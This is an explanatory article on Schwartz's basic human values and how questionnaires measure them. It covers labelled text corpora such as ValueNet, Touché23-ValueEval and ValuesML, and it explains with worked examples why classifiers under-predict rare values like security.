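# Learning Schwartz's basic human values from text: how the values are measured, and why rare or weakly expressed ones such as security are hard to learn

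## The ten values, the nineteen values and how questionnaires measure them

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values is the model of values that psychologists use most. It describes what people care about as ten broad goals, including security, benevolence and achievement, and a later version expands these to nineteen. Psychologists use questionnaires to measure how much each goal matters to a person. More recently, researchers in language technology have begun to look for the same goals in writing. Annotators mark the sentences that express security, for example, and a language model learns from these labels to label new sentences. Models learn some values better than others, partly because of the data and the training, and partly because of how Schwartz defined the values and where he drew the borders between them.

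### Ten values in a circle

A basic value is a broad goal that a person treats as a guiding principle. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, written for the European Social Survey, Schwartz (2003) explains that values apply more broadly than attitudes and norms. Honesty can matter at work, in sport, in politics and among friends, whereas an attitude usually concerns one particular object. People also rank their values, and the ranking guides what they do. In Schwartz's example, going to church may serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. A single act can therefore involve most of the ten values, and presumably so can a sentence about it.

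Schwartz derived the ten values from three requirements he considers universal: the needs of people as biological organisms, the demands of coordinated social life, and the survival and welfare of groups. Conformity, for example, comes from the second and third, because both social interactions and groups are disrupted when people don't restrain impulses that hurt others. The table below gives the defining goal of each value and, in the last column, the narrower values from a 2012 revision.

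| Basic value | Goal | Narrower values since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | No split |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | No split |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | No split |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Security | Safety, harmony and stability of society, relationships and self | Personal; societal |
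| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | No split |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is often in contact with | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

Nobody can prove such a list complete, but researchers in 18 countries have looked for gaps in it. Schwartz reports in *Basic Human Values* that they added survey items for locally important values they thought might be missing. The new items correlated with the existing values much as expected, and no eleventh value emerged.

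The table lists the values in a circular order, so the last row is next to the first. Schwartz placed compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides, an arrangement known as the Schwartz circle. The order reflects how pursuing one value affects the others. Someone intent on his own success will often neglect people who need his help, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. The same success tends to raise his standing over others, so achievement is compatible with power. The circle divides into four higher-order values. Openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) is opposite conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and self-enhancement (power, achievement) is opposite self-transcendence (benevolence, universalism). Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement.

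Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, base the order of the values on two other distinctions as well as on conflict between actions. The first is between values that concern outcomes for oneself and values that concern other people or institutions. The second is between values that protect a person against anxiety and threat and values that let a person grow. Security and power are both protective, which helps to explain why they are close together even though security belongs to conservation and power to self-enhancement.

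The circle puts the values in order, but it has no fixed distances or natural borders between them. Schwartz compares it to the colour circle, where each hue shades into the next. In 1992 he conceded that "our theory-based partitioning of the space is arbitrary" and that a better one might replace it. Psychologists can therefore divide the circle into two parts or nineteen, as their research requires, but the lack of natural borders makes it harder to decide whether a given sentence belongs under security or conformity.

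The circular order also allows predictions that an unordered list would not. If an attitude correlates most positively with one value, its correlations with the others should fall steadily in both directions around the circle. Schwartz illustrates this reasoning with the European Social Survey of 2002–3, in which more than 35,000 respondents rated the statement that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement correlated with universalism and hedonism, and disagreement with conformity and tradition, which lie on the other side of the circle.

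### From ten values to nineteen

The 2012 revision began with a practical problem in Schwartz's earlier questionnaires. He had chosen their items to cover the whole breadth of each value, so the items for a single value were rather different, people's answers to them agreed only loosely, and some items also measured the neighbouring value. Narrower values would allow more uniform items. To decide where to divide the values, Schwartz and colleagues reviewed the definitions and then examined maps of earlier answers from 344 samples in 83 countries. The maps were made with multidimensional scaling, which places items on a plane so that items people answer similarly lie close together.

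Security split fairly clearly into two values. Its definition had always covered both society and the self. On the maps, items about national safety and social order lay near tradition and rule-following, while items about a person's own safety lay near power and the protection of one's reputation. Schwartz and colleagues therefore define societal security as safety and stability in the wider society, and personal security as safety in one's immediate environment. An item about health fitted neither, and in 45% of the 255 samples that had answered the older survey, it lay well away from security.

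Separating societal from personal security affects what the value predicts. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany that Schwartz and colleagues cite, people in all three countries who gave weight to societal security tended to expect bad consequences from immigration. Personal security did not predict this expectation. A single security score would have obscured the difference, and a single security label on texts might do the same.

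Dividing six of the ten values into narrower ones gives seventeen, and adding two new values, face and humility, gives nineteen. Face is the wish to protect one's public image and avoid humiliation, and it lies between power and security. Humility is the recognition of one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things, and it lies between conservation and self-transcendence. The older questionnaires counted humility under tradition, although the definition of tradition did not mention it. Researchers can still merge neighbouring values to recover the original ten. A value, broad or narrow, is called a dimension when researchers label, predict or score it separately.

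### Asking people

Schwartz has developed four questionnaires, which he presents in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Instruments*. The oldest, the Schwartz Value Survey, lists 56 or 57 abstract values, each with a short explanation. National security, for example, is explained as a nation safe from its enemies. Respondents rate how important each value is as a guiding principle in their lives. Adolescents and people with little schooling found this hard.

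The Portrait Values Questionnaire avoids the abstraction and the word "value" by describing a person in a sentence or two and asking how much that person is like the respondent. GESIS, a German social science institute, has documented the 21-item version, in which one security portrait describes someone who wants to live in safe surroundings and avoids danger. Respondents compare the person described with themselves because, if they started from themselves, other parts of their self-image might influence a judgement that is meant to be about goals.

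The revised form, the PVQ-RR, measures the nineteen values with 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each value. The six answers run from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Only two of them express dissimilarity, because most people think well of most values and the scale needs finer distinctions among degrees of similarity.

Older instruments remain common. The review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* found 34 articles that measured Schwartz's values, of which 15 used the full Value Survey, 12 the 21-item portraits and 8 a 40-item version. The 21-item version, which the European Social Survey uses, has only two items for most values. GESIS points out that Schwartz picked these items to cover each value broadly, which keeps the agreement between them low. Analysts have separated only seven of the ten values with this version.

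Whatever the version, raw answers need one correction. Some people tick high numbers for everything and others are sparing. Researchers therefore centre the answers, subtracting each respondent's own mean over the whole questionnaire:

centred score for a value = mean of the items for that value − mean of all the respondent's items

Anna and Ben are two invented respondents to the PVQ-RR. Anna answers 5, 5 and 5 to the three items on societal security, and her mean over all 57 items is 5.0. Ben answers 4, 4 and 5, which averages 4.33, and his overall mean is 3.5. Judged by raw scores, Anna cares more about societal security. Centring subtracts each person's overall mean, which gives Anna 0 and Ben +0.83, so societal security is an average concern for Anna but ranks well above most other concerns for Ben. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* describes the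 purpose of centring as removing individual differences in the use of the scale and bringing out relative importance.

A person's value profile is the set of their centred scores on all the dimensions, read relative to one another. Since the PVQ-RR has three items for every value, the nineteen centred scores of a complete questionnaire always sum to zero, so no one can score high on everything. This suits a theory about trade-offs, but if Anna really does care more than Ben about nearly all of these goals, centring removes that difference along with the effect of her habit of ticking high numbers.

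### How well the structure holds across cultures

The first large body of evidence came from 20 countries. *Universals in the Content and Structure of Values* (Schwartz, 1992) found that most of the values had reasonably similar meanings across most groups, and that two basic oppositions organised them. The 2012 study tested the nineteen values on 6,059 people in 15 samples from ten countries. The results gave the theory good support, but the full set of 57 items fell short on one index of fit, reaching 0.87 on the six-point scale when the researchers had set a minimum of 0.90. The index rose to 0.92 after they dropped nine items and moved one to another value. On the maps, at least 17 of the 19 values had their own regions in 80% of the samples, but benevolence and universalism had changed places.

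*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) is by far the broadest test, with 53,472 respondents and 32 language versions of the PVQ-RR. When the groups were pooled with equal weight, the nineteen values fell in exactly the theorised order. This is a strong result, but the order listed in the paper puts benevolence next to self-direction, which matches the 2012 data and not the 2012 theory. The theory therefore seems to have been revised to fit the earlier data before this test. Individual groups mostly resembled the pooled map, all 49 on its first axis and 40 on its second. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly departed from it on the second.

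Reliability varies a good deal more from value to value. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as people's answers to the items for one value rise and fall together. For three items, alpha is roughly 3*r*/(1 + 2*r*), where *r* is the average correlation between them. The nineteen values had a mean alpha of 0.70, which implies an *r* of about 0.44. Schwartz and Cieciuch took 0.60 as the threshold, and fifteen values exceeded it in at least 41 of the 49 groups. The other four did worse:

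| Value | Mean alpha | Groups above 0.60 (of 49) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction–thought | 0.65 | 35 |
| Achievement | 0.60 | 27 |
| Security–personal | 0.58 | 16 |
| Humility | 0.47 | 4 |

Humility was also the least reliable value in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio, 2018), at 0.59, and Schwartz and Cieciuch suspect that no set of similar items will capture it. The low reliability of personal security, by contrast, may be due to the present three items as much as to the value itself. An earlier version of its items reached 0.76 in the 2012 samples, and the original security value, which combines personal and societal security, is reliable in most groups. The low reliability still matters to anyone who checks a model's estimate of a person against that person's questionnaire, because noise in the questionnaire scores limits how well even a perfect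 estimate can agree with them.

The structure fits the self-enhancement values least well. The model that separates achievement, dominance and resources met all the criteria of fit in only 22 groups before Schwartz and Cieciuch modified it. It fit worst in the Philippines, in Ghana and among Israeli Arabs, and fit was better in countries with higher human development. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that people under scarcity have less reason to distinguish one kind of self-interest from another. A smaller irregularity was that societal security lay closer to the centre of the map than the other values and correlated with universalism more strongly than its position predicts. They attribute this correlation to both values concerning the well-being of the wider society.

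In their data, the values had similar enough meanings across groups for researchers to compare how they correlate with other things, though there was some doubt about self-enhancement. Average levels did not pass the stricter test required for comparing countries, but the ranking within groups is still informative. The median centred score was 0.79 for benevolence–caring, 0.32 for societal security, 0.28 for personal security and −1.40 for power–dominance. Both kinds of security rank in the upper half of the nineteen values, so if security is rare in a collection of texts, it is unlikely to be because people don't care about it.

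More recent work supports using the revised questionnaire beyond the mostly Western samples of 2012. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave it to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60 and found that it measured the nineteen values and the four higher-order values consistently.

### Predicting values from text

Questionnaires measure endorsement, a person's own commitment to a value. This differs from expression, the appearance of a value in a text whether or not the writer holds it. For example, a reporter who quotes a minister's promise to defend the border has written a sentence that expresses societal security, but readers can't infer her own priorities from it.

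A value model predicts which values a text expresses, or how strongly it expresses them. It is trained on sentences that people have labeled with the values each one expresses. One common design uses an encoder, a language model such as DeBERTa that turns a sentence into a long list of numbers. A small added layer converts these numbers into nineteen probabilities, one for each value. The training procedure compares the probabilities with the human labels and computes a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. It then adjusts the weights of the layer, and usually those of the encoder too, to reduce the penalty. After many passes through the examples, the model assigns a label wherever the probability exceeds a decision threshold, such as 0.5. The nineteen decisions are separate, so a sentence may receive several labels or none.

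The alternative is to use an instruction-tuned model, which has already been trained to follow written requests. A researcher describes the values in a prompt, adds the sentence, and asks which values it expresses. The model answers in text, and its weights don't change. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) compares trained DeBERTa models with open instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on the nineteen values. Yeste and Rosso (2026) took an intermediate approach in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, adapting the generative model Gemma 2 9B to the task by training a small set of added weights.

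An encoder may already have learned a lot about language, but it learns to link a sentence to the label "societal security" from the labelled examples, so it performs worse if they are few or inconsistent. A prompted model relies on what it learned about security in earlier training, which may not match what the annotators had in mind.

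## How a value becomes a label on a text

An annotator has no questionnaire answers from the writer of a text, so she can label only the values that the text expresses. Researchers must first decide how much text she should judge at once, which list of values she should use, and what a label should record. Existing datasets differ on these points, so two models trained on different datasets to detect "security" may have learned different things.

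### What researchers have to decide

A local newspaper might write, "The town has hired more police since the burglaries." Most readers would connect this sentence with security, but that connection isn't enough to decide its label.

Researchers first choose the unit, the stretch of text that receives a label. If the unit is a sentence, the annotator judges each sentence by itself. Suppose the sentence after the police sentence is "It has made little difference." It also concerns security, but only someone who has read the police sentence can tell. An annotator who judges a whole article or post has that context. However, a long text usually touches on several values, and one set of labels for the whole text doesn't indicate which words express which value.

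The label also depends on which list of values the annotator uses. The police sentence expresses security on the ten-value list, but on the nineteen-value list the annotator has to choose between personal and societal security. Researchers can later merge nineteen-value labels into ten, but they can't split ten-value labels into nineteen. Even merging takes judgement. For example, a researcher who merges face into security ends up with more security labels than one who merges it into power, its other neighbour.

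A text may also express more than one value. Burglars break the law, so an annotator might see conformity to rules in the police sentence as well as security. If she can assign only one value, she must pick the primary one, and a model trained on her labels learns to treat the other as absent.

Most text labels don't record how strongly a value is expressed. The Portrait Values Questionnaire gives people six answers to choose from, but most text labels are yes or no, so the sentence about the police gets the same label as a furious editorial about crime. A model's predicted probability doesn't make up for this, because it estimates how likely the value is to be present, which can be very high even for a faint but unmistakable mention.

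The last decision is whether the label records direction, meaning whether something supports or threatens the value. More police should make the town safer, while the burglaries made it less safe. If the label leaves out direction, both are marked only as security.

### The labelled collections

Four collections account for much of the work on Schwartz's values in text:

| Collection | Texts | Annotators | Values | What a label records |
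|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueNet | 21,374 short scenarios | Four crowdworkers per scenario | 10 | Positive, negative or unrelated |
| Webis-ArgValues-22 | 5,270 arguments | Three crowdworkers per argument | 54, grouped into 20 | Presence |
| Touché23-ValueEval | 9,324 arguments | Three crowdworkers per argument | 54, grouped into 20 | Presence |
| ValuesML, in the English version used for ValueEval'24 | 74,231 sentences from news and manifestos | People following written guidelines | 19 | Attained, constrained or unclear |

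*ValueNet* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) covers everyday behaviour. Its scenarios come from Social-Chem-101, a large database of social situations, which was searched for keywords connected with each of the ten values. The keywords were taken from Schwartz's definitions, with words of related meaning added. The scenarios are about twelve words or word fragments long on average. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged each scenario with the definition of one value in front of them. They answered "yes" if the scenario was positive for that value, "no" if it was negative and "unrelated" if it was neither. *ValueNet* codes these answers as +1, −1 and 0, and keeps a scenario only if at least three of its four workers agreed.

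This procedure limits what the labels can show. Because Qiu and colleagues selected the scenarios by keyword, the share of security scenarios in ValueNet depends on their search and is a poor measure of how often people express security. A label also applies only to the value that the workers were asked about. A scenario labelled +1 for security may also express conformity, but it has no conformity label unless workers judged it for that value too. Qiu and colleagues released a second version of the data with extra neutral examples, which they obtained by marking scenarios with less agreement as "unrelated" (0). In that version, 0 can mean that the workers saw no connection with the value or that they couldn't agree on one.

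In the next two collections, each labelled text is an argument. *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022) introduced Webis-ArgValues-22 to study the often unstated values behind arguments. About 95% of its arguments came from the United States. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) reused most of these arguments and roughly doubled the total, adding material from other places and periods. The new material includes comments from the Conference on the Future of Europe (an online forum for EU citizens) and 279 arguments based on the Nahj al-Balagha, a collection of Islamic religious texts.

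Every argument has a conclusion, a premise, and a stance, which records whether the premise supports or opposes the conclusion. In one example, the conclusion is that economic sanctions should end, and the premise is that sanctions provide security and ensure fair treatment. The argument is labelled with societal security and concern for the welfare of all people. Its stance is "con" because the premise opposes ending sanctions, but the argument is clearly in favour of security.

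Annotators judged 54 values, more concrete than Schwartz's, in 20 categories that closely resemble his nineteen. Societal security consists of having a safe country and a stable society. Personal security includes good health, a comfortable life, freedom from debt and a sense of belonging, so it is much broader than protection from danger. The safety of one's own family comes under caring for others, which is part of benevolence, but Schwartz's original definition and the ValuesML rules count it as security. A sentence about fitting new locks on one's parents' house could therefore count as benevolence in this collection and as personal security in ValuesML, although both use nearly the same list of values.

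ValuesML is closer to what people read in public life. According to *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, the English version has 2,648 documents; 89% are news articles and the rest are political manifestos. About 14% of the sentences come from English texts. The rest are machine translations from eight languages, including Turkish, Dutch and German, so a model trained on this version learns mostly from translated news. Annotators highlighted the shortest passage that expressed a value, assigned it one or more of the nineteen values, and marked whether the value was at least partly attained or constrained.

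Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024*, which describes the ValueEval'24 competition, explains how these judgements become numbers. There are 38 columns, with an "attained" and a "constrained" column for each of 19 values. A sentence that attains societal security has 1 in that value's "attained" column and 0 in its "constrained" column, and a sentence that constrains it has the reverse. If the sentence refers to the value but the direction is unclear, both columns contain 0.5. If it doesn't refer to the value, both contain 0. For either kind of security, attainment means that something becomes safer or healthier. Attainment also covers what *should* happen. The annotation guidelines count "We need to do more to protect the environment" as attaining the value of nature, although the sentence implies that the environment isn't yet well protected.

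The competition's rules also implicitly require annotators to judge how strongly a sentence expresses a value. A sentence containing words such as "budget" or "costs" gets the label for power over resources only if those words are an essential part of it and express a motive or justification, as when a writer complains that costs are out of control. The label is yes or no, so annotators had to decide how prominent a value must be to count. Two annotators with different cut-offs will disagree about faint cases even when they understand the sentence in the same way.

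Annotators could assign several values to a sentence but rarely did. Yunis (2024), in *Arthur Schopenhauer at Touché 2024*, found that about 94% of the labelled texts had one value or none. He therefore discarded the rest and trained models to choose a single value or "no label". His entry came second, so this simplification did little harm in the competition, but such a model cannot label a sentence with both security and conformity.

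None of the four collections has labels for how strongly a text expresses a value. Such graded labels exist in other datasets, mainly for steering the behaviour of language models. ValueNet's labels have only three levels, though its scale can look graded because Qiu and colleagues trained some of their models to output any number between −1 and +1. An output of 0.4 might therefore reflect a mild case of the value or the model's uncertainty between "yes" and "unrelated".

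### Scoring a text by who agrees with it

All these annotators report the values they perceive in a text. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) built *Value Portrait*, a collection of advice texts, to assess language models, and wanted its scores to be based on the values that people actually hold. They gathered 104 questions from advice columns, online forums and conversations with chatbots, and had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o write five different answers to each. About 46 people rated each answer by how similar it was to their own thoughts, and the same people completed the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire.

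The score of an answer for a value is the Spearman correlation between these two sets of numbers, which compares rankings instead of raw scores. If no two people are tied, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of people and *d* is the difference between a person's two ranks. Suppose that five invented people read the police sentence:

| Person | Security score | Rank | Similarity to own thoughts | Rank | *d*² |
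|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3.0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3.5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 5.5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The people who care more about security tend to agree more with the sentence, so it gets a high score for security without anyone having to decide whether it is about security.

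The correlations can differ from what a reader would expect. One answer, which advises a student to involve a trusted adult because a friend has started taking drugs, correlated most strongly with conformity (0.53). Its correlations with security (0.11) and benevolence (0.03) were much weaker, although an annotator would probably see concern for the friend's welfare in it. Another answer suggests urban exploration and other free adventures as a cure for impulse spending. It has no obvious connection with safety, but people who care about security tended not to identify with it (−0.34). Han and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to write answers that each targeted one value, and only 11% matched their target.

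For individual scores to be reliable, the method needs many more raters than Han and colleagues had. They accepted a correlation if it was above 0.3 or below −0.3 and statistically significant at the 5% level. With 46 raters, chance alone produces such a correlation about 4% of the time. They tested 520 answers against ten values, which gives 5,200 combinations, so around 220 would pass even if no answer was related to anyone's values. Han and colleagues found 549. Many of these must be genuine, but a single correlation just above 0.3 is weak evidence about a particular text.

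The same caution applies to Han and colleagues' criticism of ValueNet. They took 20 of its scenarios, asked 40 people per scenario whether they would do or say what it described, and compared the answers with the respondents' scores on a values questionnaire. Answers to nine scenarios correlated with at least one value, but answers to only one correlated with the value ValueNet had assigned. For a scenario about buying gifts from Amazon Prime, which ValueNet lists under universalism, the answers even correlated negatively with universalism. Han and colleagues conclude that most of the labels probably reflect the annotators' biases and stereotypes.

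Their evidence is too weak to support that claim. With ten values to test, a scenario unrelated to all of them still has about a 40% chance of producing at least one significant correlation, if the tests are independent. Chance alone would therefore produce about eight such scenarios out of 20, and they found nine. The labels may have little to do with what people value, or 40 people and a short questionnaire may not have been enough to detect modest correlations. The labels also describe whether an action promotes a value such as security, not whether people who hold that value are more likely to take the action.

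### One sentence under every scheme

The table shows how the police sentence would probably fare under each scheme, next to a second invented sentence with the opposite message.

| Scheme | "The town has hired more police since the burglaries" | "Burglaries have risen since the town cut its police" |
|---|---|---|
| ValueNet, judged for security | +1 | −1 |
| Touché23-ValueEval, as a premise | Societal security | Societal security |
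| ValuesML, societal security | Attained 1, constrained 0 | Attained 0, constrained 1 |
| ValuesML with directions merged | Societal security: 1 | Societal security: 1 |
| ValueNet with negatives counted as presence | Security: 1 | Security: 1 |
| Value Portrait | Ten correlations, unknown until people rate it | Ten other correlations, also unknown |

Several of these entries depend on more than the sentence. ValueNet's workers would have judged it for security only if the keyword search had found it under security. If the search had found it under benevolence, they might well have answered "unrelated". For Touché23-ValueEval, somebody would first have to make the sentence into an argument by adding a conclusion. It could support "We should keep the extra officers" or oppose "We should cut the police budget". The stance would be pro in the first case and con in the second, but the label would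 most likely be societal security in both.

In ValuesML, the choice between personal and societal security depends on who is at risk. The competition's definitions reserve personal security for individuals, their families and their friends, so a threat to a town concerns societal security. "We've had an alarm fitted since our burglary" would be personal. It is harder to decide whether that sentence attains or constrains the value, because the main clause reports a gain in safety and the last three words recall a loss. A sentence can't be marked as both attaining and constraining the same value. An annotator who gives more weight to the alarm will mark it as attained. If the annotator can't decide, the sentence gets 0.5 in both the attained and constrained columns.

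Value Portrait gives the least predictable result. The police sentence might appeal to people who value security, power or conformity. It might also correlate with no value, since it states a fact that readers of all kinds could accept.

### What disappears when researchers merge the directions

Many studies don't use the direction. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* defines a single label *y* for each sentence *s* and value *v*:

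*y*(*s*, *v*) = 1 if attained(*s*, *v*) + constrained(*s*, *v*) > 0, and 0 otherwise

An unclear case also becomes 1, because 0.5 + 0.5 is greater than 0. Merging the two columns is a sensible simplification for finding out which values a text mentions, which was also the main task of ValueEval'24. It can help a model that recognises a value but can't tell whether it is attained or constrained. Systems in the competition submitted two numbers for every value, *a* for attained and *c* for constrained. The sum *a* + *c* was the system's confidence that the value was present, and *a*/(*a* + *c*) its confidence that the value was attained. Suppose a system gives the police sentence *a* = 0.35 and *c* = 0.25 for societal security. The sum is 0.60, which passes the threshold of 0.5, so the system correctly reports the value. It would have missed the value if it had applied the threshold to each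 column separately.

A researcher can't use the merged labels to find out whether newspapers portray a country as safe, since a year of good news about crime and a year of bad news might yield the same number of security labels. Models could have supplied the missing direction fairly well. In the competition, Yunis scored 0.83 for direction on the F1 scale, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms, compared with 0.52 for random guessing. His model made these predictions without information about which value was involved. Direction may therefore depend largely on whether a sentence reports something good or bad, although the near absence of sentences with several values also made his task easier.

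Merging does more damage in ValueNet, because a negative label has a different meaning there. In ValuesML, a constrained value is often something that has gone wrong in the world, whereas −1 in ValueNet usually marks behaviour that goes against the value, which is some evidence that the person is less committed to it. The *Schwartz Value Classifier*, an unofficial model shared on Hugging Face, counts both +1 and −1 as presence, following a method from *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* (2023). This recoding allows one model to be trained on both ValueNet and Touché23-ValueEval, whose arguments are labelled without a direction. The model's documentation gives the example "staying out late after telling my girlfriend I could be home early". A worker would probably label this negative for benevolence, which includes being honest and loyal. After the recoding,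 it would count as benevolence being present, just as coming home on time would.

Counting negative labels as presence is acceptable for a model that only identifies the topic, but it can reverse the result for a model that estimates what a person values. Suppose a man writes ten posts about his home life. In six he describes taking risks with his safety, such as leaving the front door unlocked all night. In two he describes taking precautions, and the other two are unrelated to security. The average of his ValueNet labels for security is (2 − 6)/10 = −0.4, which suggests that he gives safety a low priority. If negative labels count as presence, eight of his ten posts express security, and he appears to give it a high priority.

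### Expression and endorsement

Labeling whether a text attains or constrains a value still doesn't reveal what the writer values. Suppose a reporter covering a wave of burglaries writes one sentence saying that break-ins have doubled since spring, a second saying that several shops now close before dark, and a third saying that the mayor has promised more patrols. Under the ValuesML scheme, the first two sentences constrain societal security and the third attains it. The whole article expresses security, and a good value model should find it in every sentence, but that doesn't show how much the reporter herself values security.

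An article about burglaries can express concern for security whether or not the reporter who wrote it values security herself. She may be frightened by the burglaries, think her newspaper exaggerates them, or resent the extra patrols and care far more about freedom than safety. She could have written the same article in each case, because her editor chose the subject and the facts came from the events. If she covers a music festival the following week, that article will probably express pleasure and excitement, so a profile built from her articles would largely describe her assignments.

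Direction can't separate these reporters, because it marks only whether the value is attained or constrained in the text. Yunis quotes two sentences from the competition data that mention justice. In one, relatives of people killed in the Northern Ireland conflict meet to mourn them and campaign for justice, and annotators marked the value as attained. In the other, the speakers had hoped for justice for their dead relatives and it hasn't come, so the value is constrained. "Constrained" therefore doesn't mean "rejected", since the people in both sentences want justice.

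The argument collections clearly have the same problem. Of the 9,324 arguments in Touché23-ValueEval, 7,368 come from an earlier dataset, for which researchers asked crowdworkers to write one argument for and one against a given controversial position. A worker could argue for strict policing and against it within a few minutes. Both texts may express security, but they are not good evidence of how much the worker cares about it.

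First-person accounts of behaviour are more promising. Qiu and colleagues treat ValueNet as a way to profile speakers. In their example, someone who doesn't want others to use his property without permission appears to value self-direction and security. This inference is reasonable because the sentence describes the speaker's own wishes, but it still relies on Mechanical Turk workers' judgments of such statements. Qiu and colleagues didn't compare the profiles with the speakers' answers to a values questionnaire.

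The reporter might also write to a friend that she has moved to another part of town to get away from the burglaries. That sentence would be better evidence of how much she cares about her own safety than a month of her crime reports. But if a researcher simply counted the sentences that express security, it would count only once, and almost all the others would come from her work.

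## Why rare values are under-predicted

Trained models usually find common values more reliably than rare ones. Twelve of the nineteen values each appear in fewer than 3% of the ValuesML sentences used for ValueEval'24, and humility appears in only about one in 400. Rarity leaves the model with few examples to learn from. It also means that the usual decision threshold of 0.5 excludes many sentences that the model has correctly rated as more likely than most to express the value.

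### Scoring a model on a rare value

Take 10,000 sentences of which 200 express personal security, roughly its share in ValuesML. A model that never predicts personal security is right about the other 9,800. Its accuracy is 98%, although it is useless for finding the value. Researchers therefore use measures that ignore correct negatives:

precision = correct positive predictions / all positive predictions

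recall = correct positive predictions / all sentences that carry the label

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table applies them to three invented models.

| Model | Sentences marked | Marked correctly | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predicts the value | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | Undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Marks some sentences | 150 | 60 | 97.7% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
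| Marks every sentence | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Only the model that marks 150 sentences is useful, yet its accuracy is slightly lower than that of the model that marks none. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a model can't get a high F1 for a rare value by marking every sentence.

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all the values, so humility, with 31 sentences in the ValueEval'24 test set, counts as much as societal security, with 1,151. If a model's F1 for humility rises from 0 to 0.19, its macro-F1 rises by 0.01, even though the gain may depend on a handful of sentences.

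F1 scores from different corpora aren't comparable, because F1 depends on prevalence as well as on skill. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify the Values Behind Arguments* (Senthilkumar, Homayounirad and Siebert, 2025) includes a baseline that assigns every value to every argument. On the American arguments of Webis-ArgValues-22, which use twenty value categories, this baseline reaches a macro-F1 of 0.28. It would score about 0.06 on the ValueEval'24 test sentences, where each value is much rarer. A macro-F1 of 0.30 therefore barely beats the baseline on the American arguments but is well above it on the ValueEval'24 sentences.

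Prevalence can also distort comparisons within a corpus. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, Yeste and Rosso report that the same model scored 0.254 on sentences originally written in English and 0.320 on sentences translated into English. However, only 28% of the original English sentences carry any value, compared with 54% of the translated ones. When Yeste and Rosso drew samples of translated sentences that matched the English ones in the number of values per sentence, the model scored between 0.001 and 0.032 lower on the translated samples than on the English sentences.

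### What a probability of 0.5 requires

In most value models, the penalty that training reduces is a loss called binary cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. Let *y*ᵥ be 1 if a sentence carries value *v* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *p*ᵥ be the probability that the model predicts. The loss for the sentence is

*L* = −Σᵥ [*y*ᵥ log *p*ᵥ + (1 − *y*ᵥ) log(1 − *p*ᵥ)]

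where the sum runs over all nineteen values.

Now consider a group of sentences that the model can't tell apart, and suppose that a share *q* of them carry the value. The model has to give them all the same probability *p*, so their average loss for this value is

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

The derivative of the average loss with respect to *p* is −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* = *q*. With *q* = 0.3, for example, the average loss is 0.61 at *p* = 0.3, 0.69 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.76 at *p* = 0.1. The average loss is therefore lowest when the model outputs the probability of the label given the text.

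A perfectly trained model would give each of these sentences a probability of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, it would label none of them, although three in ten express the value. This minimises errors, since labelling none produces 30 errors per hundred sentences and labelling all produces 70, but it misses every sentence that expresses the value.

Bayes' rule shows why this happens so often with rare values. In terms of odds, it states that

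odds of the value given the text = odds of the value in the corpus × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common such a text is among sentences that express the value than among sentences that don't. A probability above 0.5 means odds above 1. At a prevalence of 2%, the odds in the corpus are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49, so the likelihood ratio must exceed 49. At 9%, roughly the prevalence of societal security in ValuesML, it must exceed about 10. The table gives the likelihood ratio needed at three thresholds.

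| Prevalence | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 499 | 214 | 88 |
| 2% | 49 | 21 | 8.6 |
| 9% | 10.1 | 4.3 | 1.8 |

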